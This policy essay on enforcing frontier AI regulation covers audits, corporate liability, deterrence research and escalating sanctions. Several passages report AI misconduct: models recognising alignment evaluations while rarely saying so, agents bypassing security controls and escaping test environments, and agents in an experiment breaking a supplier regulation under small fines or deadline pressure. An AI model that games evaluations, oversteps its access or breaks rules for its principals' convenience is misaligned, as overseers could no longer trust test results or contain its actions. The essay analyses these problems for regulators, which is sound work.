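In the early years of the federal rules on health records, the government relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found widespread noncompliance, and many organisations lacked basic safeguards. Defence contractors could also at first declare for themselves that they met the government's cybersecurity requirements. Audits in 2019 found that contractors did not consistently have the required protections. Some lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Many contractors now need an independent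 assessment to win contracts.

The organisations in these cases did not necessarily lie. Mitch and colleagues conclude that even well-intentioned organisations may fail to meet their obligations without independent checks. Small clinics in particular struggled with the risk assessments that the health rules required. Frontier developers have far more expertise, but the risks they have to measure are much less well understood.

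Effective oversight requires enough auditors with good tools. The health rules cover more than a million organisations, yet the number of investigators fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023 and at one point was only 60. In the payment card industry, some of the scanners that check companies' networks missed known weaknesses, so companies with serious flaws received certificates. AI regulators would have far fewer companies to inspect, so a shortage of auditors would be easier to fix than poor tools.

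Mitch and colleagues sketch three compliance regimes for AI security:

- **Government standards.** Congress would require developers of high-risk models to meet security standards. A new institute would inspect them, audit them and try to break into their systems, and it could impose fines or suspend operations.
- **Authorisation for federal use.** Developers that want to sell to federal agencies would have to pass an outside assessment and could lose their authorisation if they stopped complying.
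- **Industry certification.** A group of developers would set common standards, hire outside auditors and publish a list of certified companies.

A fourth option leaves developers to regulate themselves, with government help such as shared intelligence about threats. Mitch and colleagues expect government standards to produce the most security and compliance, but also the heaviest burden. They expect industry certification to be weaker because companies could choose not to join, although helping to write the standards might make members more committed to them. These are informed judgments, because public data on the security of companies in the other industries was too limited to show which approach worked best.

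### Is AI harder to verify than a weapons programme?

Koonin (2026) argues in *Regulating AI Development* that AI is harder to verify than earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. A nuclear weapons programme needs large plants and rare materials, which satellites and inspectors can find. A biological weapons programme can be much smaller, but it may still leave signs, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences or large animal trials. AI training leaves no comparable signs, because a computer system training a dangerous model may look the same from outside as one forecasting the weather. Anyone with the finished model can also copy it in seconds.

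This is a strong objection to a treaty that tries to stop AI development everywhere, but a weaker one to a law that covers a few known companies. Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), trained on rented computers. By a common rule of thumb, training it on 15 trillion words and word fragments would take about 6 × 10^24 operations, roughly a sixteenth of SB 53's threshold. A frontier model takes far more computing power, and the regulator already knows who the main developers are, so it doesn't have to search for secret laboratories to check whether a company like OpenAI ran a test.

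Koonin accepts that domestic oversight can make developers more transparent and accountable. He would require US developers to keep detailed records of their tests and incidents and show them confidentially to a government body. But he warns that such requirements can turn into "compliance theater". A developer might also move abroad or release its model publicly if it found the supervision intolerable.

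His comparison does identify a real difficulty inside companies. AI models are harder to check than uranium, which an inspector can weigh, because a developer could train or run an extra model on computers that it says it is using for something else. At the higher assurance levels, auditors would therefore track how the developer uses all its computing power and look for any that is unaccounted for.

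### Passing the test without meeting its purpose

In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software in millions of diesel cars that detected official emissions tests. The software kept pollution low during a test, but on the road it let the cars emit far more nitrogen oxides than the rules allowed. Regulators could measure exhaust precisely, but they did so under conditions the software could detect. Independent researchers exposed the difference by testing cars on the road.

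A dishonest AI developer could do much the same by training a model to behave well on the tests it expects a regulator to use, or by submitting a safer version than the one it sells. Auditors can keep some tests secret and check that the model they tested is the one customers get. They can also examine how the model behaves in ordinary use, like testing a car on the road.

With AI, this can happen even if the developer is honest, because a model may recognise a test without being designed to. In December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as intended.

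Transcripts don't always show when a model has recognized a test. In British tests described in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. A regulator who reads the transcripts could therefore miss most of these cases.

A model can show signs of test awareness without behaving differently because of it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of transcripts, a judge linked signs of test awareness inside the model to a concrete choice, but Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or whether it made the behaviour better or worse.

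What a test can prove depends heavily on that missing estimate. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 1,000 test scenarios. If suspecting a test doesn't change how the model behaves, a regulator can be 95% confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations. But suppose the model suspects a test in 96% of the scenarios and always behaves well when it does. Then only the other 40 scenarios are informative, and the regulator can be 95% confident only that the model would misbehave in fewer than about 7% of situations like those 40.

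A rule that says "the model must pass this test" can therefore fail to protect the public even if the developer follows it in good faith. The drafter could require developers to report how often a model identified a situation as a possible test and to investigate whether this changed its behaviour. Until developers can tell whether it did, a passed test should count as only part of the evidence that a model is safe, together with limits on what it can do and monitoring after release.

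### Duties that are easy to check and duties that matter

The duties that are easiest to check, such as publishing a framework, often protect the public least. An auditor can count the days a developer's staff spent testing, but has to know the field well to judge whether they tested for the right things. Even an expert cannot yet confirm that a model has no hidden goals.

Suppose the fine for breaking either of two duties is $10 million. Publishing a report costs $1 million, and the regulator catches 90% of developers that don't do it, so the expected fine is $9 million and even an unwilling developer will publish. Searching carefully for signs of loss of control costs $5 million, but the regulator catches only 10% of careless searches. The expected fine is then $1 million, so an unwilling developer will search carelessly, even if a careful search would do far more for safety than the report.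 To make a careful search worth the money, the regulator would have to catch more than half of careless searches or raise the fine above $50 million.

If the legislature dropped the second duty because it is so hard to enforce, it would lose the careful searches that some developers would have done because the law asked for them. If it keeps the duty, those developers spend $5 million that a careless rival saves. If it replaces the duty with something easier to count, such as 20 days of testing, developers may focus on reaching that number. Mitch and colleagues heard a similar complaint that detailed security rules can lead companies to tick boxes and assume they are secure.

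A better substitute is a duty that is easy to check and makes the important work easier to check too. For example, a law could require developers to keep full records of every safety test, including abandoned ones. An inspector could ask for last month's records without warning and have a second team repeat some of the tests. If a model later caused harm, investigators could check the records to see how carefully the developer had tested it.

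## How do rules for organisations differ from rules for individuals?

A driver who breaks the speed limit chooses the speed, reads the speedometer and pays the fine. In a company, one employee may run a safety test, another may report the results and a third may decide to release the model, while the shareholders pay the fine. In both Becker's condition and the story of Professor Procrastinate, the violator is a single person. For a company, that simplification can hide why a violation happens and what would prevent it.

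### Many employees, one company

Employees of the same company can want different things from a regulator. Susan Silbey of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a colleague studied safety practices at several sites and found that people saw the regulator as an ally, a threat or an obstacle, depending partly on their expertise and authority. A developer's safety researchers might welcome a compulsory 20-day test because it would help them resist colleagues who want an earlier release. Anyone who predicts that the company won't comply is then partly predicting that these researchers will lose the argument. A rule can change that outcome, for example by giving the safety team direct access to the board.

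OpenAI recently had a conflict of this kind when it dismissed three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators, Duball reports. One of them confirmed having been OpenAI's contact for two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, during reviews of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may now tell outside reviewers less.

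Information in a company is also scattered across teams. One team may learn that a model sometimes gets around restrictions, while another team that hasn't seen those results gives the model internet access. Neither team has done anything obviously wrong, but nobody knows enough to see the danger. A rule for a company may therefore have to specify who must share information with whom, for instance by requiring one named person to read both teams' results before a test begins.

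*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) explains that under American federal law, a company is liable for crimes that its employees, including clerks and truck drivers, commit as part of their jobs, even if they disobeyed instructions. Many American states limit the company's liability to crimes involving its board or senior management, according to ProMarket. That can shield the company, and it gives senior staff a reason not to find out what their juniors are doing.

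### What a company can change

Most people can't do much about their eyesight or reaction times, but a company largely chooses how much it can do. Suppose a proper assessment takes 600 working days of expert time, so a developer with ten testers needs 60 days for each model. If it releases a model every 30 days, it can't assess them all, but only because of its own staffing and timetable. It could hire ten more testers or release half as many models. A regulator that hears "we can't" should therefore ask when the company fixed its release dates and whether it could have hired more people.

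Companies can also help write the rules they have to follow. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, played a prominent role in devising the principles of the White House accord, according to people who spoke to the news site Semafor. Duball reports that Zuckerberg circulated a preliminary version before the president met AI executives. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said afterwards that the companies would have to make the commitments more specific, which would give them much of the say over what they have promised.

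Regulated organisations can help make a rule more realistic because they know what is feasible. But Krawiec warns in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* that businesses and their lawyers can also push the interpretation of an incomplete rule in their favour after it has passed, while officials and courts are still working out how to apply it. An individual driver rarely has any influence over how a court interprets a speed limit.

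Violations are also harder to plan for when there are only a few companies. If each of 10,000 drivers has a 5% chance of speeding on a given day, and they decide independently, the number of speeders will nearly always be between 450 and 550. The authorities can plan for that without knowing which drivers will speed. With six developers and the same 5% chance, the average is 0.3 violators, which is little use for planning. The regulator needs to know which developer has a release due, is short of money or has just lost its head of safety.

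A regulator can learn far more about six companies than about 10,000 drivers, but a law written around how one company is expected to behave can look like a punishment for something the company hasn't done. Lawmakers can avoid this by setting a condition that applies to every developer, such as an extra inspection for any that leaves its top safety job vacant for 60 days.

### How strict liability can discourage self-policing

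A company is strictly liable if it has to pay for every violation by its staff, however hard it tried to prevent them. Arlen and Kraakman showed that strict liability can discourage a company from looking for violations, even though it sounds like the toughest possible rule.

Companies can reduce violations through prevention or policing. Preventive measures make a violation harder or less rewarding without affecting the chance that the authorities discover it. For example, a developer might require two people to approve any copying of model weights. Policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, make discovery more likely. They deter some violations, but they also produce evidence of the ones that still happen, and a strictly liable company has to pay for those.

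Without monitoring, a hypothetical company's staff would commit ten violations a year. The state would detect 10% of them and fine the company 100 for each one detected. Monitoring would reduce the violations to six but raise the detection rate to 30%.

| Company's choice | Violations | Share detected | Fine for each | Expected fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | 10 | 10% | 100 | 100 |
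| Monitoring, full fine | 6 | 30% | 100 | 180 |
| Monitoring and reporting, half fine | 6 | 30% | 50 | 90 |

Under the full fine, the company would pay 80 more in expected fines if it monitored, even though monitoring prevented four violations, and it would also bear the cost of monitoring. Raising the fine makes this worse. At 1,000 per violation, monitoring would increase its expected fines from 1,000 to 1,800. If the law instead halves the fine for companies that monitor and report, monitoring saves the company 10 in expected fines.

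That saving makes monitoring worthwhile for the company only if monitoring costs less than 10. If it costs 50, the legislature could raise the fines tenfold, to 1,000 without monitoring and 500 with it, so that monitoring would save 100. Arlen and Kraakman similarly recommend high penalties, with a reduction for companies that do their duty to monitor, investigate and report.

Arlen and Kraakman would still charge those companies a reduced fine. A company that pays nothing for the remaining six violations has little reason to prevent them, and may expand a harmful activity because other people bear the harm. They therefore set the reduced fine at the harm from a violation divided by the chance of detection. If each violation in the example does 15 of harm, the reduced fine is 15 divided by 0.3, or 50.

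Companies have reason to worry that their own records will be used against them. American prosecutors used the securities firm Princeton Newport's trading records and taped phone calls as evidence of alleged wrongdoing. California's complaint against OpenAI includes the company's own count of more than 80 losses of control during testing, a number that a developer without logs could not have given the state.

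A reduced fine for companies that read their logs can also make their threats to staff more believable. Employees may doubt that anybody will read the logs, especially if they know that finding a violation would cost the company money. The discount gives them more reason to expect that somebody will.

In the United States, federal sentencing guidelines have offered lower penalties to companies with compliance programmes since 1991, but Arlen and Kraakman thought the incentives were badly designed. Coffee (2022) finds that companies still rarely report their own misconduct, and that even record fines seldom affect their share prices. A discount on a fine they can easily absorb gives companies little reason to confess.

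### Making senior managers liable

A fine on a company makes its owners poorer, but managers usually decide whether to comply. Suppose an executive owns 0.1% of the company and will receive a $2 million bonus if a model comes out this quarter. If an early release leads to a $1 million fine, the executive's share of the loss is $1,000. The executive may also have left by the time the state proves a violation.

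Arlen and Kraakman acknowledge that in a company with many shareholders, managers bear much of the burden of preventing violations but don't directly pay for the company's liability. Steinbuch (2012) argues in *The Executive Internalization Approach to High Risk Corporate Behavior* that holding only the company liable is inefficient when it recklessly sells very risky products.

Individual liability can't replace corporate liability. No executive could pay for $1 billion of damage, and a company can often identify the guilty employee more cheaply than the state can. The two may work best together, with the company paying for the harm and a manager being personally liable for breaching a specific duty.

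It is harder to decide what a manager should answer for when someone else broke the rules. Buell, a law professor at Duke University, thinks incentives aimed at managers are more important in such cases, but also harder to design well. One solution is to punish managers for their own omissions. Arlen and Kraakman mention a 1989 California law that makes managers personally liable if they fail to report certain violations. In British financial regulation, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime makes individual managers accountable. A frontier AI law could similarly make a named executive responsible for ensuring that the loss-of-control assessment is done and that the board receives the results.

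Managers who fear punishment for what they know may avoid learning about dangers, so a duty to report known dangers also requires a duty to ask about them. Managers might also approve vaguer safety frameworks, since these are harder to violate.

The penalty can be a fine or lost pay rather than prison. Arlen and Kraakman cite evidence that a likely but fairly small fine deters individuals more than an unlikely large one with the same expected cost. An executive who would probably lose a year's bonus for skipping an assessment may take more care than one who would face a tiny chance of jail.

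### Requiring companies to manage their own risks

Regulators can also influence what happens inside a company by regulating its planning. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides a company's work into planning, acting and producing results, and regulators can intervene at any of these stages. A rule about acting might prescribe a particular safety test, while a rule about results might limit how often agents escape from their test environments. Under management-based regulation, the company must analyse its own risks, write a plan to control them and follow it. SB 53 is mostly of this kind, because it makes developers follow rules they write themselves.

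Food producers have worked under such rules for decades. American inspectors used to check meat by looking at it and smelling it, which doesn't reveal most bacteria. In 1996, the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to take more responsibility for finding hazards:

1. The plant lists what could go wrong at each stage of processing.
2. It identifies the points where it can control each hazard, and sets a limit for each point.
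3. It decides how and how often to check those limits.
4. If a limit fails, it corrects the cause and keeps unsafe food off the market.
5. It keeps records that inspectors can read.

The plant doesn't need approval for its plan, but inspectors can later find it inadequate, and they can take their own samples of the food. The US government adopted a similar approach for dangerous chemicals after more than 2,000 people died in the 1984 accident in Bhopal, India.

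Coglianese and Lazer find that this approach can work when companies differ from one another and their results are hard to monitor. Companies know most about their own risks, and managers may find rules they wrote more reasonable. Frontier developers use fairly similar methods, so the main reason to apply the approach to them is that their results are hard to monitor. But this also makes the approach riskier for AI than for food, because an inspector who suspects a poor plan can test the meat for bacteria, while nobody has an equally reliable test for loss of control.

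Supporters of the approach argue that a company's behaviour depends on how it is run internally, as well as on the penalties it faces. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, call internal management "the vital ingredient in combating regulatory problems". The main objection is that good management is easy to fake. A developer can appoint a safety committee, train its staff and write a long plan without changing how it tests models.

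Writing after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Krawiec found little evidence that compliance programmes reduce misconduct, and growing evidence that they may be largely for show. Courts can see whether a programme exists but not easily whether it works, so a dishonest company can copy the outward signs of a working programme and still get a lower penalty. Honest companies may also waste money on extra procedures because they would look careless without them.

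Her objection applies to the half-price fine in the example above. If the company in the table sets up a sham programme that finds nothing, it still has ten violations and a 10% detection rate, but its expected fines fall from 100 to 50, which is less than the 90 it would pay after monitoring properly. The discount should therefore depend on what the monitoring finds. With a developer's agreement, inspectors could stage 20 harmless violations and count how many the developer detects and reports. A company that catches 18 would deserve the lower fine more than one that catches two, regardless of their written procedures.

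### What research shows about deterring companies

Studies of corporate crime might show whether companies respond to penalties differently from individuals. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, reviewed the research on whether laws, punishments and regulatory measures such as inspections reduce offending. They counted 265 eligible studies and calculated 25 average effects for different interventions and kinds of study. Sixteen pointed towards deterrence, but only four were statistically significant, meaning chance alone would rarely produce such a result.

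The table compares companies with individuals such as managers and employees. It gives average correlations from studies that looked at a single period. A positive number means less offending, zero means no relationship and 1 means a perfect relationship.

| Intervention | Companies | Individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | 0.08 (10 results), not significant | 0.03 (11 results), not significant |
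| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | −0.06 (18 results), not significant | 0.10 (2 results), significant |
| Several kinds together | 0.11 (6 results), significant | 0.10 (5 results), significant |

Only combinations of different measures show consistent signs of deterrence. The effect is small, as a correlation of 0.11 explains only about 1% of the differences in offending between companies.

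The results for regulatory policy depend on the kind of study. In one review, eight results from comparisons of groups of companies showed a significant deterrent effect, although the review's summary wrongly says that regulatory policy had no significant effect on companies. A follow-up, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), used 80 results from 58 studies. Of the single strategies, only regulatory policy significantly deterred companies, and again not in every kind of study.

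The review by Simpson and colleagues gives little support to the idea that punishing managers works better than fining companies. The evidence that individuals and companies respond differently is weak, because the significant correlation for individuals comes from just two results, and punishment had no clear effect on either group. Simpson and colleagues do offer a possible reason why the two might differ. A company may react slowly to a new rule, much as the economist Kenneth Boulding compared a corporation to an elephant that plods along, oblivious to its riders, whereas a manager who knows the inspector personally, or who could lose a job over a breach, may react at once.

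It has serious weaknesses:

- Many of the averages rest on fewer than ten results.
- Most of the studies looked at one period, so they can't easily show whether inspections changed behaviour or inspectors simply visited the worst offenders.
- Experiments and studies that controlled for other influences tended to find less deterrence than weaker studies did.
- Nearly half the results concerned environmental offences, and fewer than 1% concerned consumer safety.

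The lack of an effect in this research doesn't prove that large penalties would fail. Corporate offenders have usually faced a low risk of detection and modest fines, so we can learn little from the studies about a penalty that takes a developer's main product off the market. But the evidence also doesn't show that a higher fine alone would make developers comply.

### Regulating the developer or the model

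Lawmakers also have to decide what a law covers. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that it should cover large developers, not particular models or uses of AI. Their sample wording applies to anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They estimate that five to ten American companies build frontier systems.

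One objection to the usual threshold of 10^26 training operations is that training is no longer the only source of a model's abilities. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, which worked through a problem before answering and did better when given more time to do so. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding but almost certainly fell below the threshold.

The computing total is also hard to define. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include computing used to produce artificial training data or to run failed experiments. States might decide differently, and developers could arrange their work to stay just below the threshold. Accountants can measure a company's total spending more easily, and the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the list of leading models.

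If a law applied only to models with dangerous abilities, such as being able to help build a biological weapon, developers would have a reason not to investigate whether their models had them. Arlen and Kraakman found a similar flaw in strict liability, under which a company can be better off not looking for problems. A threshold based on spending avoids this because test results don't affect whether a developer is covered.

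Ball and Ramakrishnan's strongest argument is that some dangers don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a training method, fail to notice a saboteur on its staff or quietly abolish its safety committee. Two models might be safe separately but dangerous together if one can act independently and the other has secret knowledge of biological weapons. Banks are similar, because bad management can make a safe account risky overnight, whereas a pill that has left the factory usually doesn't become more dangerous when its maker changes its procedures.

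One objection is that developers could avoid the law by splitting their spending between subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that such a trick would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers.

They find it harder to answer the objection that the law would miss dangerous companies behind the frontier. If the cost of training a model fell from $1 billion to $100 million, a smaller company could build it without reaching the threshold. They accept that rules for the largest developers might be insufficient in that case, and they have no very good answer for the smaller ones. But they still think the leading developers would need special oversight, because their newest systems could pose unfamiliar risks. Ball has since joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, though the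 paper doesn't represent government policy.

SB 53 combines the two approaches. Training a large enough model brings a company under the law, but many of the duties concern the company's internal practices. Ball and Ramakrishnan thought such a combination could be a sensible intermediate step. It can cover how a developer uses its models in-house, but it could still miss a company whose powerful systems consist of many small models.

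### Breaches that no employee chose

In 2026, some of the most serious incidents began with AI agents, models that carry out tasks independently, rather than with an employee's decision to break a rule. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed further cases. Duball reports that by 30 September it had notified 100 outside organisations of what it called "misaligned activity". Some of its models had bypassed security controls or might have disrupted online services. The affected systems included government websites in Australia and the United States.

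The word "misaligned" implies that nobody at OpenAI meant the agents to do this, but regulation usually assumes that people control the activities they answer for. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, argue that autonomous AI can break the link between control and responsibility. In research that Microsoft helped to fund, they consider whether the law could treat an agent like an employee. They think an agent is less predictable than a person, and that nobody can rely on its explanation of why it acted.

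The law could also treat an agent as a tool. Reed and colleagues point out that responsibility for a faulty tool usually depends on whether its owner could have foreseen the failure and took suitable precautions. A bank that uses another company's model may be unable to foresee much, because the developer knows how the model can fail, while the bank knows only how it will use the model.

A frontier developer that runs its own agents has a weaker excuse if one escapes. It trained the model, chose the task and set up the computers, so it doesn't depend on another company for the information it needs. It might not have foreseen the first escape, but it can hardly say the same of the next. It can also decide whether an agent gets internet access.

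### An experiment on agents and fines

Companies might hope to prevent such breaches by including the law in an agent's instructions. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested this approach in August with twelve models. Each model acted as a purchasing assistant for a simulated company and had to choose a printer toner supplier. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 but lacked an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and took longer to deliver.

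The researchers told each model about a state regulation on certified suppliers, varying the wording and the penalty and repeating each request 25 times. Across these variations, the models chose a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. Neither standard benchmark scores nor the developers' descriptions of their training predicted which models would comply.

Mentioning a small fine could reduce compliance. When the instructions said the law "requires" certified suppliers but mentioned no penalty, Google's Gemini 3 Flash complied every time. When they added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, it complied 34% of the time. The fine only equalled the saving from breaking the rule, so with an audit unlikely, a purchaser who cared only about money would take the risk. When an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, the model again complied every time.

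The effect varied greatly between models. Under the same command and small fine, five of the twelve still complied every time, and the compliance rates of four others were at most 12 percentage points lower than without a fine. With only 25 repetitions, such small drops could be due to chance. People sometimes behave as Gemini did. In a study that Okamoto and colleagues cite, parents picked up their children late more often after a daycare centre introduced a fine, apparently because they saw it as a price for extra time.

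Pressure from inside the simulated company often had a stronger effect. When a manager gave the assistant full discretion, compliance fell to zero in 15 of 48 combinations of model and penalty. An urgent deadline reduced every model's compliance to 9% or less when the fine was small and the rule was worded neutrally. Adding an instruction to follow all laws, whatever a user asked, fully restored compliance under deadline pressure in only one model.

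In about 96% of the violations, the model mentioned the rule in its stated reasoning, so somebody reading the responses could have caught most of them. A company could also route urgent purchases to a human. Okamoto and colleagues' results show that a company can issue a correct instruction, intend to obey the law and still end up in breach. The tests mostly used downloadable models in an invented office, and buying the wrong toner is very different from breaking into a website, so the results don't show how often a frontier developer's own agents would break a rule.

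### What "will not comply" means for an agent

When a regulator predicts that a developer "will not comply", it usually means that somebody there will decide to break the rule. An agent may breach the rule without anyone deciding to break it, but the developer can still know that breaches will happen. If an agent enters an outside system once in every 10,000 tasks, a developer that runs a million tasks a month should expect about 100 breaches a month, though it can't predict which tasks will cause them.

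The important decision is whether to keep running agents that commit breaches at that rate. A developer that didn't know the rate may have made an honest mistake, though it could still be at fault for not measuring it. If it knows the rate and could lower it but carries on as before, it is choosing to accept the breaches, even if it calls each one an accident.

Fining a developer for each breach by its AI agents can influence how it operates, even though the agents have no money to lose. At $100,000 each, 100 breaches a month would cost the developer $10 million if the state learned of them all. If better containment costs $5 million a month and prevents 90 of them, the developer saves $9 million in fines and comes out $4 million ahead. It could also reduce its fines by running fewer tasks.

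The state won't learn of every breach unless the developer keeps logs and reports what it finds, so the law should fine developers less for breaches they report than for breaches they conceal. The regulator then needs to forecast how often each developer's agents will cause a breach, and whether its managers will pay to make breaches less frequent when a release is due.

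## Should enforcement begin with cooperation or with sanctions?

When a regulator learns that a developer has broken a rule, it can start with a conversation or with a fine. A fine makes sense if the developer broke the rule because doing so was profitable. It does much less if the developer made a mistake, and some political theorists think it can even make a cooperative company less willing to comply.

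### Planning for knaves

In a 1741 essay on the British Parliament, the philosopher David Hume endorsed the maxim that, when designing a government, "every man ought to be supposed a knave" who pursues only his private interest. Hume knew that most people aren't like this, and found it strange that a maxim could be true in politics but false in fact. He explained that honour restrains people who act alone, whereas someone who acts with a group needs only the group's approval. The maxim therefore fits companies better than individuals. An engineer who cuts a safety test short might be ashamed to tell a stranger about it, but colleagues who want the model released may be grateful.

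In 1897, the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a similar character, the "bad man", who doesn't care whether an act is wrong, only what a court will do about it. Holmes mainly wanted to separate law from morality and to help lawyers predict court decisions. But *Legal Design for the "Good Man"* (Stone, 2016) explains that economists turned the bad man into a method for designing laws, in which penalties are set so that a self-interested person will do what the legislature wants. Becker's condition for deterring a violation is an example.

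Planning for violations is attractive when one careless developer could cause a catastrophe. A penalty strong enough to make the least scrupulous of six developers comply should be more than enough for the other five, provided it does not make them less willing to cooperate.

### How sanctions can spoil willingness

The philosopher Philip Pettit disputes that assumption. He contrasts "deviant-centred" institutions, which use sanctions strong enough to deter the most selfish person, with "complier-centred" ones, which start from people who are already fairly willing to comply. In *Institutional Design and Rational Choice* (1996), he argues from rational choice theory, the approach economists use, rather than from an optimistic view of human nature. He finds that it supports subtler designs than the theory's critics expect.

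Tena-Sánchez (2011), in *Exploring Mechanisms of Institutional Design which Promote Compliance*, sets out Pettit's reasons for thinking that heavy sanctions can backfire:

- **They invite calculation.** Most library users never consider stealing a book, so they never estimate their chance of getting away with it. A prominent penalty can make them think of theft as an option.
- **They crowd out better motives.** People who did something because it was right may start doing it only for the reward or to avoid the punishment.
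- **They label people.** Workers whose employer treats them as cheats may begin to behave like cheats.
- **They draw attention to loopholes.** An employee who has to watch the clock all day also learns when nobody else is watching it.
- **They suggest that others are cheating.** A tough new penalty implies that violations are common, which weakens the case for complying.

Harsh penalties may also keep conscientious people out of an activity. Companies can resist together, too. Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan, who studied American regulation in the early 1980s, described firms that shared loopholes and lobbied against the rules. The government responded with more detailed rules, and inspectors ended up pursuing simple, visible violations while deeper problems continued.

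All of these effects are plausible, but their size matters. Suppose five of six developers are each 98% likely to comply and the sixth is 20% likely. The expected number of violators is 0.9. If heavy sanctions raise the sixth developer's chance of complying to 80%, they reduce the expected number of violators unless they also lower the other five's chances to below 86%. That would be a large drop, so planning for the knave can be right even if Pettit's effects are real.

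His argument is strongest for duties that are hard to check. Someone who complies only out of fear will stop whenever the chance of getting caught is low enough. Fear may be enough to make a developer publish a report, but a careful search for hidden dangers depends much more on researchers who want to find them.

Pettit would keep sanctions, but he would first screen people and options. For example, a developer could keep anyone whose bonus depends on a release date off the committee that approves the release. This implies only that such a person would face a temptation, not that they are dishonest. He would then use mild sanctions that don't insult the people they apply to, followed by harsher ones for those who keep breaking the rules.

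### The day-care experiment

The best-known evidence that a fine can backfire is the day-care study that Okamoto and colleagues cited. The economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini ran it in 1998 at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, and published it as *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late.

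For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. In the fifth week, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels. The other four centres changed nothing.

At the six centres with the fine, the number of late parents rose over the next few weeks and settled at about twice its earlier level. The centres dropped the fine at the start of week 17, but lateness stayed high until the study ended after week 20. There was no such increase at the other four centres.

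Gneezy and Rustichini suggested two explanations. Parents may not have known at first what a centre would do if they were often late, such as refusing to keep their child, and may have learned from the fine that the likely consequence was only $3. Alternatively, parents may have seen the teacher's waiting as a favour that they shouldn't abuse, until the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Under either explanation, dropping the fine wouldn't undo what parents had learned.

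The first explanation applies fairly easily to companies. Before a law sets a maximum fine of $1 million, a developer's lawyers may worry about lawsuits, a ban or angry legislators. Afterwards, they may tell the board that a breach costs $1 million. They could be wrong, because other laws still apply, but a small fine can make breaching a serious duty look cheap.

The second explanation is less certain to apply, since companies put prices on things all the time and may not think in terms of favours. But their employees might. A manager who is uneasy about skipping a test might feel better once the finance department has budgeted for the fine.

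The experiment tested one small fine for a minor inconvenience, so it doesn't show that large penalties backfire. A fine of 1,000 shekels would probably have brought nearly everyone in on time. The research on corporate crime that Simpson and colleagues reviewed also gives no clear sign that punishing companies makes them behave worse. The lesson for a legislature is to avoid token fines for important duties. It could use orders to stop instead of fines, or set a fine large enough that nobody would mistake it for a fee.

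### Law for the "good man"

Stone argues that even people who obey the law for its own sake do so for different reasons, and a rule can affect them differently. Lawmakers who plan for the bad man often assume instead that good people will simply do what the law says.

She imagines four factory owners. Betty is purely selfish and emits 150 units of pollution. Ivan, Dan and Polly each emit 50, because they think it would be wrong to emit more. The legislature then bans emissions above 100 units and sets a fine large enough to make Betty comply.

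Ivan obeys laws because he thinks obedience has value in itself. He can obey this one while emitting 50 units, so he changes nothing. Polly obeys because breaking the law usually turns out badly, and she has no reason to change either. Dan, however, obeys because he thinks the law reflects expert judgment. If he concludes that the experts consider 100 units harmless enough, he may raise his emissions from 50 to 100.

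In this example, Betty's reduction exactly offsets Dan's increase, so total pollution stays at 300 units. With a second owner like Dan, the law would increase the total from 350 to 400.

A minimum testing period could have the same effect on AI developers. Suppose a careful developer spends 40 days testing each model and a careless one spends five. If the law requires 20 days, the careless developer has to do more, but the careful one may decide that experts recommend 20. Even if its safety researchers disagree, executives who want an earlier release can cite the legal minimum. The legislature can reduce this risk by explaining that 20 days is a minimum and that meeting it does not show a model is safe. It could also require each developer to justify the length of its tests, though an unwilling developer would find that requirement easier to abuse than a fixed minimum.

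### The ladder

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a way to deal with willing and unwilling companies under the same law. The regulator starts with persuasion and becomes harsher only if the company doesn't cooperate. In their example for business regulation, the steps are:

1. persuasion
2. a warning letter
3. a civil penalty, such as a fine
4. a criminal penalty
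5. suspension of the company's licence
6. permanent loss of the licence

Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid because they expected the regulator to settle most cases at the bottom. The regulator uses the mildest measure that works. Tena-Sánchez describes it as moving up only after exhausting the step below. If the company starts to cooperate, the regulator can move back down.

They called the top step the "benign big gun". It supports persuasion because the company knows where a refusal will eventually lead, so the regulator can be polite. The middle steps matter too, because a regulator that could only close companies would never close one over a late report, and companies would know it. A regulator that also has middle steps can credibly threaten a small fine for the late report and a larger one if the company ignores the first.

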